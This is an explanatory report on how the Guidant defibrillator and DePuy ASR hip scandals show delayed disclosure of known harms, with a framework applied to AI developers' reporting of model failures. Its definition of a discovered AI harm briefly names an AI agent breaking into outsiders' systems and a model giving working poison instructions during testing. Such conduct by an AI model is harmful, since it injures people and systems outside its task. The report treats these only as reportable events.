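# What medical implant scandals teach about disclosing AI harms

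## How implants and AI models are watched after release

Medical implants are devices that surgeons place in the body to stay, such as artificial hips, pelvic mesh, breast implants, and defibrillators that shock the heart back into rhythm. Regulators check these products before sale, but afterward they depend heavily on manufacturers to report problems. Several manufacturers knew of serious harms, or held evidence of them, long before patients and doctors heard about them. Developers of artificial intelligence are now in a similar position. Very large numbers of people use their systems, which the developers can observe more closely than any outsider, and they are often the first to decide who hears about a failure. To compare the two fields, a reader needs to know how each one finds harm and needs a common way to establish who knew what, and when.

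### Why some harms appear only after release

A clinical trial can rule out common harms but not rare ones. If a harm strikes each patient with probability p, the chance that a trial of n patients contains no case is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5 percent and solving for p gives roughly 3/n. Drug-safety specialists call this the rule of three. As *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes, they use it to conclude that when nobody in a trial suffers a given harm, the true rate could still be as high as 3/n. A trial of 300 people with no failures therefore leaves open a failure rate of one in 100, which would mean 1,000 failures if 100,000 people then received the device. According to *Statistician expert witnesses in agreement on relative hazards*, researchers would have to follow some 3,000 to 5,000 patients without seeing a case to be 95 to 99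 percent confident that a harm is rarer than one in 1,000.

*Summaries of harms in systematic reviews are unreliable Paper 1* notes that the drug trials that support approval are often too small and too short to detect any but the most common harms, and that researchers rarely choose a harm as the main outcome. *Postmarket Clinical Evidence for High-Risk Therapeutic Medical Devices* reports that the evidence for high-risk devices typically consists of one feasibility study and one pivotal study, which is the main trial behind the regulator's decision.

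Slow failures are missed for a different reason, which is that trials can end before the failures appear. *Characteristics of Pivotal Trials and FDA Review of Innovative Devices* examined 27 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave priority review between 2006 and 2013. The median pivotal trial lasted three years, and the shortest, for a glucose monitor, lasted three months. A three-year trial would not detect a hip implant that loosens in its sixth year. The FDA can order further studies after approval, but manufacturers have less reason to hurry once the product is on sale. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* cites findings that only about one in three of these mandated studies were completed and published within eight to ten years.

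### From market entry to recall

Medical devices have two main routes to market in the United States. Under 510(k) clearance, the maker of a low- or moderate-risk device shows that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Under premarket approval, the maker of a high-risk device must show that it is safe and effective without relying on comparison to an older product. The FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* explains that a clearance review uses clinical data only "as appropriate", so a device can reach patients without a clinical trial of its own. The agency adds that fewer than 2 percent of cleared devices are recalled in either of the two more serious classes in a given year. This is somewhat reassuring, but the figure covers only problems that somebody found and acted on.

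Post-market surveillance is the collection and study of safety data on a product after it goes on sale. Its basic unit is the adverse-event report, a notice to a regulator that a product may have caused or contributed to a death, injury or dangerous malfunction. US manufacturers must file these reports, generally within 30 days. Doctors and patients can file them voluntarily, but manufacturers file the vast majority, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive.

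Under device law, the duty to report already covers near misses, events that did no serious harm but could have. *Post-market surveillance of medical devices* (2023), from Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), counts an event as reportable if it caused no injury but could do so if it happened again. The FDA's *Medical Device Reporting for Manufacturers* (2016) has a similar rule, and adds that a maker should presume that any malfunction that has happened once will happen again. A death or serious injury that results from a user's mistake is also reportable, since such mistakes often reflect poor labelling or design.

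The reports go into a public database, MAUDE, but they cannot show how common a harm is. The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns against using them to estimate rates, because many events go unreported and the database lacks information on how often people use each device. Forty reports of a broken wire would be alarming if 1,000 patients had the device and much less so if 400,000 did.

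A registry records every patient who receives a type of implant and matches each revision (a second operation to repair or replace the implant) to the same patient's original operation. Its staff can then calculate what share of each model surgeons have had to revise after one, five or ten years. For *Frequency of safety signals from scientific reports, manufactures, registers, and other sources*, Ren, Hoogervorst and colleagues (2025) picked 30 hip and knee implants at random and looked for published safety warnings about them. They found warnings for 21. Warnings for 18 of those came from registries, eight from scientific papers, seven from regulators' websites and none from the manufacturers' own websites; some implants had warnings from more than one source.

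Registries count revision surgeries, so they miss pain or loosening that has not yet led to surgery, and they cannot establish why an implant model fails. They can also be too slow. Ren and colleagues note that more than a million patients had received metal-on-metal hips by the time safety concerns about their higher revision rates circulated internationally.

A manufacturer that decides to act can remove a device or correct it. A removal takes the device away from where it is used. A correction repairs, relabels or inspects the device without taking it back, and under the definitions in the FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)* it can consist of monitoring the patient. This matters for implants when removal means another operation. The FDA classes either step as a recall if the product breaks laws the agency enforces, so an implant recall may consist of a letter and leave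 the device in the patient. The FDA then grades the hazard from class I, a reasonable probability of serious harm or death, down to class III, where harm is unlikely.

The recall letter goes to the manufacturer's direct customers, who pass it on to their own customers "where appropriate". The FDA reserves public warnings for urgent cases where other ways of stopping the product's use seem inadequate. A patient can easily be the last to hear, and these rules don't guarantee that the patient hears at all.

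### Who holds the information

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 3,934 device recalls begun between fiscal years 2020 and 2024. The manufacturer had identified the problem in 96 percent of them, according to GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025). The FDA can order a recall, but it last did so in 1992.

The 96 percent figure fairly reflects where the information collects. Complaints reach a manufacturer by telephone and email, and through sales representatives, service staff, lawyers and scientific articles. Hospitals send back failed devices, and the company's engineers take them apart and test them. The company also knows how many devices it has sold. A doctor has none of this information, and a patient knows only what happened with their own device. If a fault affects one device in 1,000, a surgeon who implants 50 a year should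 expect to see it once in twenty years, and will reasonably put it down to bad luck.

The FDA relies mostly on manufacturers to report problems with their devices, though its inspectors sometimes find problems that went unreported. GAO describes a blanket for warming hypothermia patients that had overheated and burned skin. The manufacturer had not reported the burns, and the FDA learned of them only when an investigator visited the site in 2023. In 2021, Philips recalled more than 15 million breathing machines because foam inside them was breaking down. ProPublica reported that the company had received thousands of complaints before the recall without notifying the FDA.

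### Five dates

"When did the company know?" is too loose a question to compare cases with. Five dates are more useful:

1. **First internal record.** Someone in the company writes down the harm or the fault, in a complaint file, a test report or a repair log.
2. **Recognition.** A person with the authority to act understands what the record means.
3. **Notice to the regulator.**
4. **Notice to those exposed.** For implants this means patients and their doctors. Where doctors heard first, the two dates need separate treatment.
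5. **Public disclosure.** Anyone can find out, whether from the company, a regulator, a court or a newspaper.

Suppose a company makes an implanted pump that releases painkiller near the spine. In March a technician opens a returned pump, finds a cracked seal and records the crack as ordinary wear. By September the repair database holds eleven such entries, made by different technicians in four countries. In November an engineer preparing the yearly quality figures notices that all eleven seals came from one supplier. She tells the head of quality, who realizes that a cracked seal could release a week's dose in an hour. The company reports the problem to the FDA in December, writes to hospitals in February and answers a newspaper's questions in May.

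In March, the company had recorded the fact, but nobody there had grasped the danger. An executive who testifies that the company first understood the problem in November and a lawyer who shows the jury the March entry may both be telling the truth.

Device law handles this by setting an awareness date, when the company is treated as knowing about the problem and the reporting clock starts. For ordinary reports, the FDA considers a manufacturer aware as soon as any employee has information that reasonably suggests a reportable event. For the most urgent reports, where the company must act to prevent substantial harm to public health, the manufacturer counts as aware only when the information reaches a supervisor of technical or regulatory staff, or someone whose job is to collect and report adverse events. The first rule puts the awareness date close to date one, and the second puts it close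 to date two. If a technician should have seen that a cracked seal was dangerous, the pump company's report could have been due in April under the first rule, about seven months before the head of quality understood the problem.

The gaps between the dates also have different causes. An eight-month gap between recording a problem and recognizing it suggests poor filing and that nobody was looking for patterns, which better systems can fix. If the delay comes after the problem is recognized, it is usually because somebody decided to wait.

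### The AI counterpart

A deployed model is a trained AI system that people outside the developer can use, through a chat application or other companies' software. An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, such as running code, opening files, visiting websites or sending messages, with little or no human approval between steps. An internal-only model is one that the developer has not released and only its own staff use. Although only staff give it instructions, an internal model that works as an agent with internet access can still harm outsiders.

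An AI developer can in some ways observe how its product is used better than an implant maker can. Logs can contain the user's request, the model's reply and, for an agent, each command and each outside system it contacted, and automated monitors can search them for signs of trouble. The developer can also count uses, so it often has the denominator that device regulators lack for calculating how often harm occurs. But some customers' contracts restrict what the developer may keep or read, and once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), others can run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't monitor it.

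The larger gap is in information about what happens to people afterwards. The MHRA warns makers of medical software that harm is most likely to be indirect, and gives the example of a skin-cancer app whose wrong result leads the user not to see a specialist. General AI models raise the same difficulty. A hospital can send a broken defibrillator back to its maker, but a chatbot's developer may have the full transcript of a conversation and still not know what the person did next.

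Like clinical trials, tests before release can miss rare failures, and AI models are then used on a much larger scale. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), written mostly by researchers at the AI developer Anthropic, points out that test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. By the rule of three, 1,000 test queries without a failure can't rule out a failure rate as high as three in 1,000. If real queries resembled the test queries, that rate would produce up to three million failures per billion queries.

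AI developers have a tool that device makers lack, because they can put the same question to a model thousands of times. Jones and colleagues used this to estimate, for each test query, the probability that the model gives a dangerous answer, even where its first answer was harmless. The highest probabilities rose regularly as the number of queries grew, so the researchers could use the rise from the worst 1 percent to the worst 0.1 percent in a small test to predict the worst query in a much larger deployment. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method assumes that test queries come from the same mix as real ones, which is a strong assumption when people keep finding new uses for a product. Even so, it makes it harder for developers to claim that nobody could have foreseen a rare failure.

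For a fair comparison with implants, the definition of a "discovered harm" should follow the device rules and set three conditions. First, an event has occurred in public use, in the developer's internal use or in a test. Second, the developer has a record suggesting that the model's output or action caused the event or contributed to it. Third, the event seriously harmed people, their property or their computer systems, or would be likely to do so if it happened again in real use. A break-in by an AI agent qualifies even if the agent took nothing. A test in which a model gives working instructions for a poison also qualifies, as a near miss. A poor score on a reasoning benchmark does not qualify, and neither does a forecast, such as a general worry that models might one day deceive their makers.

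The five dates also apply to AI models, with two adjustments. First, the people exposed include outsiders whose systems an agent entered, as well as users. Second, because logs record almost everything automatically, the first internal record must be the first entry that marks the event as a problem, whether that is a monitor's alert, a complaint or an employee's note. A log line that no person or monitor has flagged shows only that the developer could have found out.

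## How Guidant fixed a defibrillator fault without telling doctors

An implanted defibrillator can go years without having to deliver a shock, so a fault in its shocking circuit may go unnoticed until the patient's heart enters a lethal rhythm. Guidant, one of the three largest makers of heart devices, found such a fault in 2002 and changed its production line the same year. It did not tell doctors until May 2005, after a college student had died.

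### A repair for new units only

The insulation on a wire inside Guidant's Ventak Prizm 2 DR defibrillator could deteriorate. When the device fired, the current could then arc, or jump the gap, and short-circuit the device instead of reaching the heart. According to Judge Donovan Frank's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2010) in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, Guidant later admitted that it had discovered the problem in 2002, changed the device in April, and on November 13 begun fitting an insulating sleeve over a tube inside it.

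The repairs worked. After the story broke, Guidant commissioned a panel of outside experts to investigate. *Report of the Independent Panel of Guidant Corporation* (Myerburg, Apostolakis and colleagues, 2006) reported that by then one unit had failed among the 11,000 built between the two changes, and none among the roughly 18,000 built after the second.

A manufacturer needs FDA approval before changing a high-risk device in a way that affects its safety or effectiveness. It can make lesser changes without prior approval and list them in a yearly report. In August 2003 Guidant listed the sleeve as a lesser change and wrote that "device performance is unaffected by this change". It admitted in 2010 that this was false. The false statement let Guidant avoid a review in which the FDA would have had good reason to ask why the device needed the sleeve.

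About 26,000 units built before April 2002 still had the original design. Guidant could not repair the ones already in patients, whereas an AI developer can silently replace a model on its own servers. Guidant could have stopped selling the units not yet implanted, but it kept selling them. Over roughly the next year, surgeons implanted more than 4,000 unrepaired units, according to Myerburg and colleagues. Guidant shipped about 1,300 of these from its own inventory. The rest were already with its sales force or in hospitals, and Guidant did not try to get them back.

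Part of the explanation is how Guidant tracked failures. Its engineers opened a "trend", a file on a recurring failure, in May 2002 and closed it the following April. More failures came in, but the engineer watching them left the file closed because the company had already fixed the problem, though only in new units. Guidant had counted 21 failures by the time it reopened the file in November 2004. The heart-device division's chief medical officer had learned of the failures that March, in a casual conversation with a sales representative at a cardiology conference.

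This makes it hard to say when Guidant recognized the fault. The people who could redesign the product understood the fault by April 2002, but those who could warn doctors may not have understood it until much later, since nobody had the job of asking what the redesign meant for patients who already had the old version.

### The second device

Poor communication is a weaker explanation for what happened with the Contak Renewal, a combined defibrillator and pacemaker that Guidant sold in two versions. According to prosecutors, Guidant discovered a similar short circuit in the Renewal in early 2004. When a Renewal detected a problem, it beeped, and a doctor who checked it might then see a yellow screen with the words "shorted shock lead". The screen displayed instructions to test the leads, which are the wires that run from the device to the heart, but no warning that the device itself might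 be at fault.

In July 2004 Guidant learned that a doctor in Spain had followed these instructions, found nothing wrong with the leads and sent the patient home. About a week later the patient's heart went into crisis, the Renewal delivered no treatment, and the patient died. Myerburg and colleagues reported that Guidant blamed a wire misfed during manufacture, and that the FDA agreed to leave the case out of forecasts for the design flaw. But in court, Guidant admitted that this was its first report of a death from the flaw. On either account, the fault was not in the leads, where the on-screen instructions had told the doctor to look.

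Guidant stopped shipping Renewals on August 26, 2004. An internal committee then recommended that hospitals keep implanting those already in the field (283 units and another 85 on consignment) because the failure rate was within predictions. It also wanted to hold back the factory's stock because those predictions were so uncertain. Myerburg and colleagues called this reasoning inconsistent. To explain the shortage, the committee proposed telling the sales force about "a manufacturing process/yield issue".

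In January 2005 the committee considered withdrawing the old units. One alternative was to wait for statistical certainty, but by then "most or all pre-fix devices will have been implanted", leaving nothing to recall. The division's senior officers had been reviewing the Renewal since the previous September, so they had recognized the problem before this delay. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Medical Device Manufacturer Guidant Sentenced for Failure to Report Defibrillator Safety Problems* summarizes prosecutors' later sentencing memorandum, which described a strategy of reducing the risk without alarming the FDA and said that Guidant advised sales representatives to tell doctors that "nothing was broken".

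### A death and two doctors

Joshua Oukrop had a genetic heart disease that can cause sudden death. Surgeons implanted a Prizm defibrillator in him in October 2001, and twelve routine checks found no problem. He died on March 14, 2005, aged 21, while on vacation in Utah. Guidant examined his defibrillator and found that it had short-circuited.

One of his cardiologists, Barry Maron (2006), described what followed to the Senate Judiciary Committee in *Need for Reform in the Medical Device (Implantable Defibrillator) Industry*. He learned at a meeting with four Guidant executives that the company had known of the defect for more than three years and had documented 25 other cases. The executives thought it prudent to keep such information private and asked for his opinion. He told them that doing so would be "the biggest mistake you could ever make", but they disagreed. Maron then had to tell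 Oukrop's father, who had a defibrillator himself.

Maron's colleague Robert Hauser had run one of the companies from which Guidant was formed. The two doctors told The New York Times that they had urged Guidant to warn other physicians, and that it declined because it did not consider the problem significant (*Citing Flaws Maker Recalls Heart Devices*, 2005). The newspaper broke the story in late May. Guidant's letter to doctors, dated May 23 according to Medical Device Daily (2005), went out just as the article was appearing. Myerburg and colleagues concluded that, under its own criteria, Guidant would not have sent a letter or recalled the Prizm without the newspaper's report.

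The FDA already held some of the evidence. Guidant had filed reports on individual short circuits in the agency's public database. In February 2005 it also sent the agency an annual report with a table showing ten Prizm short circuits in the year to May 2004. Barry Meier (2005), who covered the affair for the newspaper, reported in *F.D.A. Had Report of Short Circuit in Heart Devices* that the table was on page 60 of a 96-page section. The agency treated such filings as confidential, and its device chief said sorting out what to release would tie up too many resources. Hauser thought publishing the figures might have saved Oukrop, who died a month after the FDA received them. Guidant had given doctors a summary that put the model's survival rate at 98.14 percent after three and a half years but did not separate worn batteries from electrical failures.

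On June 17, 2005 Guidant issued safety advisories on both devices. The FDA put them in class I, its most serious category of recall.

| | Ventak Prizm 2 DR | Contak Renewal |
|---|---|---|
| First internal record | By April 2002 | By early 2004 |
| Recognition | April 2002 by those who redesigned it; March 2004 by the chief medical officer | By August 2004 |
| Notice to the FDA | Reports on single units; first table of short circuits in February 2005; full account in June 2005 | Reports on single units; full account in June 2005 |
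| Notice to doctors | May 2005 | Partial and misleading in March 2005; full in June 2005 |
| Public disclosure | May 2005 | June 2005 |

### Why a "product update" broke the law

In March 2005, about two weeks before Oukrop died, Guidant sent doctors a letter with new instructions on how to respond to the Renewal's yellow screen. It called the letter a "Product Update" but sent it by overnight delivery, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *US v. Guidant LLC* (2011). By then Guidant knew of twelve arcing incidents. The letter did not mention those incidents, the death in Spain, or the flaw itself.

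US law requires a manufacturer to send the FDA a written report within ten working days of any correction it makes to reduce a risk to health. Relabelling a device counts as a correction, and labelling includes written material that accompanies the product, so new instructions to doctors can qualify even if the device itself doesn't change. "Risk to health" covers reversible harm and cases where the probability of serious harm is remote, so a low failure rate doesn't exempt a manufacturer from reporting.

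Guidant had told the FDA about the twelve incidents in separate filings, so it could say that the agency had the facts. A correction report would have added the company's own judgement that those facts were serious enough for doctors to change what they did. That judgement is especially useful to a regulator, and a company withholds it when it presents a safety fix as routine. The rule on correction reports also spares the regulator an argument about causes, because the time limit for reporting starts when the company acts, whether or not it has proved why the device fails.

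Prosecutors did not have to prove that Guidant meant to deceive anyone. "Our intention is not a defense," the company's lawyer, Dan Scott, said in court, according to MPR News in *Judge weighs concerns with Guidant plea*.

### The guilty plea

Prosecutors charged Guidant in February 2010, after a four-year investigation. In April it pleaded guilty to making a false and misleading report to the FDA about the Prizm and to failing to report the correction to the Renewal, both misdemeanours. The plea agreement set a fine of $253,962,251 and a forfeiture of $42,079,675, a total of just over $296 million. Prosecutors called it the largest criminal penalty ever imposed on a device company. It was about 1 percent of the $27 billion that Boston Scientific had paid for Guidant in 2006.

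Lawyers for patients objected that the deal gave their clients no restitution. Hauser and Maron wrote to the judge that Boston Scientific's shareholders would pay the whole fine while the guilty parties escaped full accountability. Judge Frank rejected the agreement on April 27, mainly because it did not include probation. The government had argued that probation would be meaningless for a subsidiary that no longer did business, but Frank was not persuaded, noting that Guidant had changed its corporate form less than two weeks before prosecutors filed the charges. He also wanted to know where the forfeited money would go, and suggested using a good part of it to repay Medicare, the public insurance programme that had covered many of the patients.

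The judge ruled against the patients on restitution. Legally, a victim is someone directly harmed by the offence itself. The first offence was a false report in 2003 about a change that had made the device safer, and the second was failing in 2005 to send the FDA a copy of a letter that doctors did receive. He found no evidence that either act had injured anyone.

The reasoning is sound on the charges before him, but those charges were narrow. Both concerned reports to the regulator, and neither covered Guidant's three-year failure to tell doctors and patients about the fault or its sale of the old stock. The government pursued the sales in a civil suit, which Boston Scientific settled for $30 million in 2013 with no finding of liability.

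In January 2011 Judge Frank imposed the same fine and forfeiture and added three years of probation, with quarterly reports and unannounced inspections of the company's records. Guidant also had to tell its employees and shareholders about the conviction. No individual was charged in the case. Maron had asked Congress in 2006 to make it a crime to knowingly sell defective defibrillators for high-risk patients. He wanted the law drawn narrowly so that it would not frighten honest companies whose products occasionally have random defects.

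Boston Scientific's chief executive, Ray Elliott, said in a statement that Guidant's staff had "acted in good faith" and thought they were obeying the law (NS Medical Devices, *Boston Scientific settles agreement with DOJ on Guidant probe*, 2009).

### Could a warning do more harm than the fault?

Guidant argued that failures were rare and that replacement surgery could be more dangerous than leaving a device in, and much of this was right. By June 2005, 28 of the 26,000 older Prizms were known to have failed, or about one in 930. No adjustment would remove the fault, so a patient with a Prizm could only keep it or have it replaced.

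Replacement also carries a risk of infection. According to the physician's blog drwes (2012), after the rival manufacturer Medtronic offered to replace defibrillators with a battery fault, infections from the operations were more common than the failures the operations were meant to prevent. The post gives no figures, but the concern is real because doctors react strongly to warnings. Myerburg and colleagues cited a survey in which up to 30 percent of the heart-rhythm specialists who replied would recommend replacement at a malfunction rate of only one in 10,000. In another small survey, of 37 implanting physicians, surgeons had removed between 24 and 39 percent of the devices in five recalled product groups.

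Let f be the chance that the fault disables the device when the patient needs it, s the chance that the patient will need a life-saving shock, and r the chance that the replacement operation kills the patient. If a disabled device means death, replacement lowers the overall risk of death only when f × s is greater than r. Guidant's highest forecast failure rate for the Prizm was 0.24 percent. For a patient with a one in ten chance of needing a shock, f × s is then 0.024 percent, so replacement makes sense only if the operation kills fewer than about one patient in 4,200. For a patient certain to need a shock, the threshold is about one in 420. The right advice for most patients could therefore be to keep the device, while a few who are very likely to need a shock would be better off with a new one.

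Only a doctor who knows the patient can estimate s, and the doctor cannot do the calculation without knowing f. Oukrop's physicians said they would have replaced his device promptly if they had known about the fault. The argument about surgery therefore supports sending doctors a careful letter that advises against routine replacement, which Guidant did once it had no choice. Some patients would still have had operations they did not need, and some of those operations would probably have gone wrong. But by staying silent, Guidant made the choice for every patient, including those for whom keeping the device was the wrong choice.

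The argument is even weaker for the unrepaired units on hospital shelves, because replacing an unused defibrillator with a newer one requires no extra surgery. The argument doesn't justify misleading the FDA at all, since the agency could have weighed the risk of a public warning itself.

Guidant was also less sure of the failure rate than its argument required. It could count a failure only if someone suspected the device and sent it back, and when a heart patient dies suddenly, the family may bury the defibrillator untested. Myerburg and colleagues found that the company made no allowance for such missed cases. In June 2005 Guidant forecast that between 0.20 and 0.59 percent of Renewals would fail over their lifetime. By September its forecast for those still in patients was 0.72 to 1.83 percent. By then doctors were returning devices in large numbers, and laboratory tests were provoking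 failures in about one in 85 of the returned Renewals. These were not a random sample, and a failure in a laboratory test is not the same as one in a patient. Still, Guidant's failure to tell doctors about the fault had helped to keep down the estimate it used to defend its silence.

### New guidance on warnings

Guidant's old policy was to contact doctors when a device performed worse than predicted, or when the company had a useful strategy to recommend. A rare but lethal fault could meet neither condition. Myerburg and colleagues proposed that a single event should be enough to trigger a review of whether to alert doctors if it carried a risk of death or serious injury, had a known or suspected cause, and was likely to recur in other patients. They declined to set a minimum number of failures. An outside group of experts would advise on each case, much as independent monitors do in a clinical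 trial. Once a company had found and fixed a life-threatening defect, that group and an internal one would promptly consider whether to stop shipments and retrieve unrepaired stock. If surgeons had already implanted unrepaired units, the company should inform the hospitals, doctors and patients.

The Heart Rhythm Society, the specialists' professional body, drafted its own recommendations in 2006, including independent review of device performance by physicians, engineers and statisticians, Medical Device Daily reported. Guidant, by then part of Boston Scientific, agreed to adopt all of them and called for an industry-wide safety panel. Guidant's two main competitors did not endorse the panel, according to a news report reproduced by the law firm Greg Monforton. Medtronic chose instead to consult more outside physicians, and said it would send recall notices directly to patients as well as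 to their doctors.

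## How a national registry exposed DePuy's ASR hip

Only Guidant knew both how many of its defibrillators had failed and how many patients carried them. DePuy, an orthopaedic company owned by Johnson & Johnson, had less control over the figures for its Articular Surface Replacement (ASR) hip because Australia's national joint registry was also counting the operations. In 2007 the registry reported that surgeons were replacing the ASR at more than twice the rate of comparable implants. DePuy withdrew the hip from Australia in December 2009 and recalled it worldwide in August 2010, after about 93,000 people had received one.

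### Two implants with the same cup

An artificial hip is a ball that turns inside a cup. Usually the ball is metal and the cup has a plastic lining, which slowly wears away. The lining wears out fastest in younger, more active patients, so manufacturers tried making both surfaces of metal. In theory, a film of fluid keeps the surfaces apart and they hardly wear. DePuy sold the ASR in two versions that used the same metal cup. The resurfacing version capped the patient's own thighbone with metal, while the ASR XL, a total hip replacement, replaced the top of the bone.

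The ASR went on sale in Europe in 2003. European rules did not then require a trial in patients, and *Out of joint* (Cohen, 2011) found that DePuy had relied on laboratory tests, including simulators. At a debate in Helsinki in 2005, Derek McMinn, who had designed a competing implant, argued that the ASR's shallow cup would increase wear. In 2008 David Langton, a surgical researcher in the north of England, told a conference attended by DePuy representatives that the edge of the cup was rubbing against the ball.

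The FDA regarded hip resurfacing as a new technique and asked for a clinical trial of the ASR's resurfacing version, which it eventually refused to approve. It had cleared the other version, the ASR XL, in 2005 through the 510(k) route, which required no trial. About a third of all ASR patients were Americans. Meier (2012), in *Hip Device Phaseout Followed F.D.A. Data Request*, reported that the ASR XL was failing even more often than the version the FDA had refused, according to British registry data.

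### How a registry finds a bad implant

The FDA was receiving complaints about the ASR throughout this period. *DePuy ASR timeline*, a law firm's tally, lists 12 in 2006, 87 in 2007 and 239 in 2008. Some of the twentyfold rise would be expected, because the number of patients with the hip was growing and the earliest implants were getting older.

To judge a hip implant from the number of complaints, we need to know how many patients received it. Suppose 60 patients complain that a certain hip failed within five years. About 5 percent of hips typically need replacing in that time. If surgeons implanted 500 of these hips, 12 percent have failed, which is more than twice the usual rate. If they implanted 5,000, only 1.2 percent have failed, which is unusually good.

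A registry can be used to calculate how often an implant needs revision because hospitals report every operation, including the ones that go well. *Data Resource Profile* (Zhou, Wall and colleagues, 2025) puts the Australian registry's coverage at 99 percent of joint replacements. The registry counts a revision whenever a surgeon removes, replaces or adds any part of the implant.

The next step is to check whether chance could explain the result. At a normal failure rate of 5 percent, 500 hips would lead to about 25 revisions. The standard deviation, which measures how much that count typically varies by chance, is √(500 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 4.9. Sixty revisions is 35 too many, or about seven standard deviations, which would almost never happen by chance. Small samples are harder to judge. If three of only 20 hips need revision, the rate is three times normal, but a sound implant would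 do at least that badly about 8 percent of the time.

Patients also receive their implants in different years, so a registry has to account for how long each implant has been in use. *Outcome and reproducibility of data concerning the Oxford unicompartmental knee arthroplasty* reports revision figures for a partial knee implant. Surgeons had revised 8.5 percent of the knees in the Swedish registry and 6.2 percent in the Finnish one, but the Swedish registry had followed its patients for five years on average and the Finnish one for less than three. For every 100 years of implant use, Sweden had 1.7 revisions and Finland 2.3, though the difference could be due to chance.

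Most figures for the ASR are cumulative revision rates, which estimate the share of hips that surgeons will have revised by a given time after the first operation. For example, a registry might have 100 hips, of which surgeons revise two in the first year. Only 50 have been in place long enough to complete a second year, and surgeons revise two of those during that year. Dividing the four revisions by all 100 hips gives 4 percent. But a hip's chance of lasting both years is 0.98 × 0.96, or about 94 percent, so the two-year revision rate is about 6 percent. The simple percentage understates the revision rate of a new implant with growing sales, because most of its patients have not had it long enough for problems to appear.

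The Australian registry's software now searches for implants with more than twice the median revision rate for their class and tests whether the excess could be due to chance. Statisticians and clinical directors then check whether differences among the patients explain it, and an independent panel of surgeons decides whether to name the implant in the annual report. These checks take time, but they protect good implants from being named unfairly. Surgeons may use one model mainly in difficult cases, and among hundreds of implants a few will have high revision rates by chance.

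### The warnings of 2006 to 2008

In 2006 the registry reported that surgeons were revising the ASR resurfacing implant more often than McMinn's, though the difference was not statistically significant. By 2007 it was an outlier, with a two-year revision rate of 5.16 percent when about 2 percent would have been normal. Even the low end of the 95 percent confidence interval, 3.5 to 7.56 percent, was above normal. Graves, the registry's director, wrote in *What is happening with hip replacement?* (2011) that the registry identified both versions of the ASR as outliers in 2008 and again in 2009. Cohen reported that, by Graves's count, the registry warned DePuy and the Australian regulator 17 times between 2007 and 2009.

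DePuy also had its own evidence. In 2007 its staff reported that the ASR's wear test results "do not meet the set acceptance criteria", according to the law firm Patrick Malone Law. At a conference in Dallas that year, a DePuy engineer presented blood tests from patients two years after surgery. In 30 percent of the women and 7.5 percent of the men, the tests showed markedly raised levels of metal ions, which are charged particles released by worn cobalt and chromium.

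A DePuy engineer later testified that by 2008 an English surgeon's reports of high metal levels, particularly in women, had convinced company officials that they needed to redesign the implant quickly. A sales official wrote that year that the company would "ultimately need a cup redesign" but that the short-term action was to "manage perceptions". According to testimony at the first trial, DePuy stopped work on the redesign that September. In February of that year, it had placed a promotional article in the *Daily Telegraph* featuring a young woman who said the ASR had changed her life.

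### Surgeons or the implant?

DePuy responded to the registry by saying that surgeons were putting the cup in badly. This was reasonable at first, since the cup's position affects how fast it wears. Parliament of Australia's *High revision rates*, a chapter of a Senate inquiry report, records that the regulator's expert advisers also suspected in 2007 that the operation was too difficult. The regulator accepted DePuy's proposal to give surgeons extra training. DePuy also sent out a paper by one of the ASR's designers, who argued that Australian surgeons were still learning the technique and had almost double the revision rate of the surgeons who designed it.

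Graves said that the registry found the same failure rate among surgeons who had implanted many ASRs as among those who had implanted few. If skill had been the problem, the more experienced surgeons should have had fewer failures. The blood tests presented in Dallas also suggested that skill was not the problem, because the ASR's designers had performed those operations, but the engineer still blamed surgical technique. In the American trial, one of the most experienced surgeons, Tony Nargol, had the most fractures, and the FDA asked DePuy to explain why. When Nargol later reported damaged tissue around some of his patients' implants, someone at the company wrote in an email that they were confident that, with effective management, his published data would show it was "not a device related complication".

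Even if poor surgical technique explained the ASR's failures, a hip that only the best surgeons can place safely is the wrong hip for most patients. DePuy partly accepted this in Australia, where it made training a condition of sale. Minutes from May 2008 show that many surgeons were reluctant to take the training and that sales had fallen sharply. They also show that DePuy had approached the regulator "recognising that the revision rate is unacceptable", more than two years before the worldwide recall.

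Some doctors had reasons to keep quiet. Nargol told Cohen that surgeons with ties to DePuy had stopped using the ASR without reporting what they saw. Langton said that a senior surgeon had advised him to seek a consultancy with the company instead of presenting his data. A registry depends much less on doctors choosing to speak up, because hospital staff fill in a form at every operation. The maker, Johnson & Johnson, had sent the Australian regulator only 69 adverse-event reports about the ASR by the time it was withdrawn there, although every early revision was reportable. The company could report only the revisions it heard about, but even a 2 percent revision rate among the 5,500 Australian patients would have meant 110 revisions.

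### A "business decision"

In August 2009 the FDA told DePuy in a confidential letter that it would not approve the resurfacing version. According to Meier, the agency found the metal levels in some patients' blood "concerning" and wrote that the hip was doing somewhat worse abroad than DePuy's data indicated. DePuy did not tell doctors or patients about the letter. Within weeks its executives had begun planning to phase out both versions while selling the remaining stock, much as Guidant had kept selling its unrepaired defibrillators. DePuy announced the phase-out in November. The following spring an official wrote that the phase-out would end when the stock ran out, not on a fixed date.

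In Johnson & Johnson's *Our Response to the New York Times Regarding the ASR Hip System* (2012), DePuy's president, Andrew Ekdahl, denied that the FDA had found a safety problem. He wrote that the agency had asked for more data and that DePuy dropped the application because demand for resurfacing was falling, which he called "purely a business decision". But Meier reported that in 2009 another DePuy executive told colleagues the FDA had refused the implant because of its high revision rate in clinical trials.

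DePuy likewise attributed the phase-out to falling demand. Demand probably was falling, but partly because of concern about safety. Graves credited the registry's findings with a large drop in Australian use, and in Britain Nargol had announced in early 2009 that he was going back to McMinn's implant. When surgeons abandon a product because it fails, a company that stops making it for lack of sales is still responding to a safety problem. Calling the phase-out commercial also allowed DePuy to keep selling hips that a safety recall would have removed from sale.

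### From 13 percent to 37 percent

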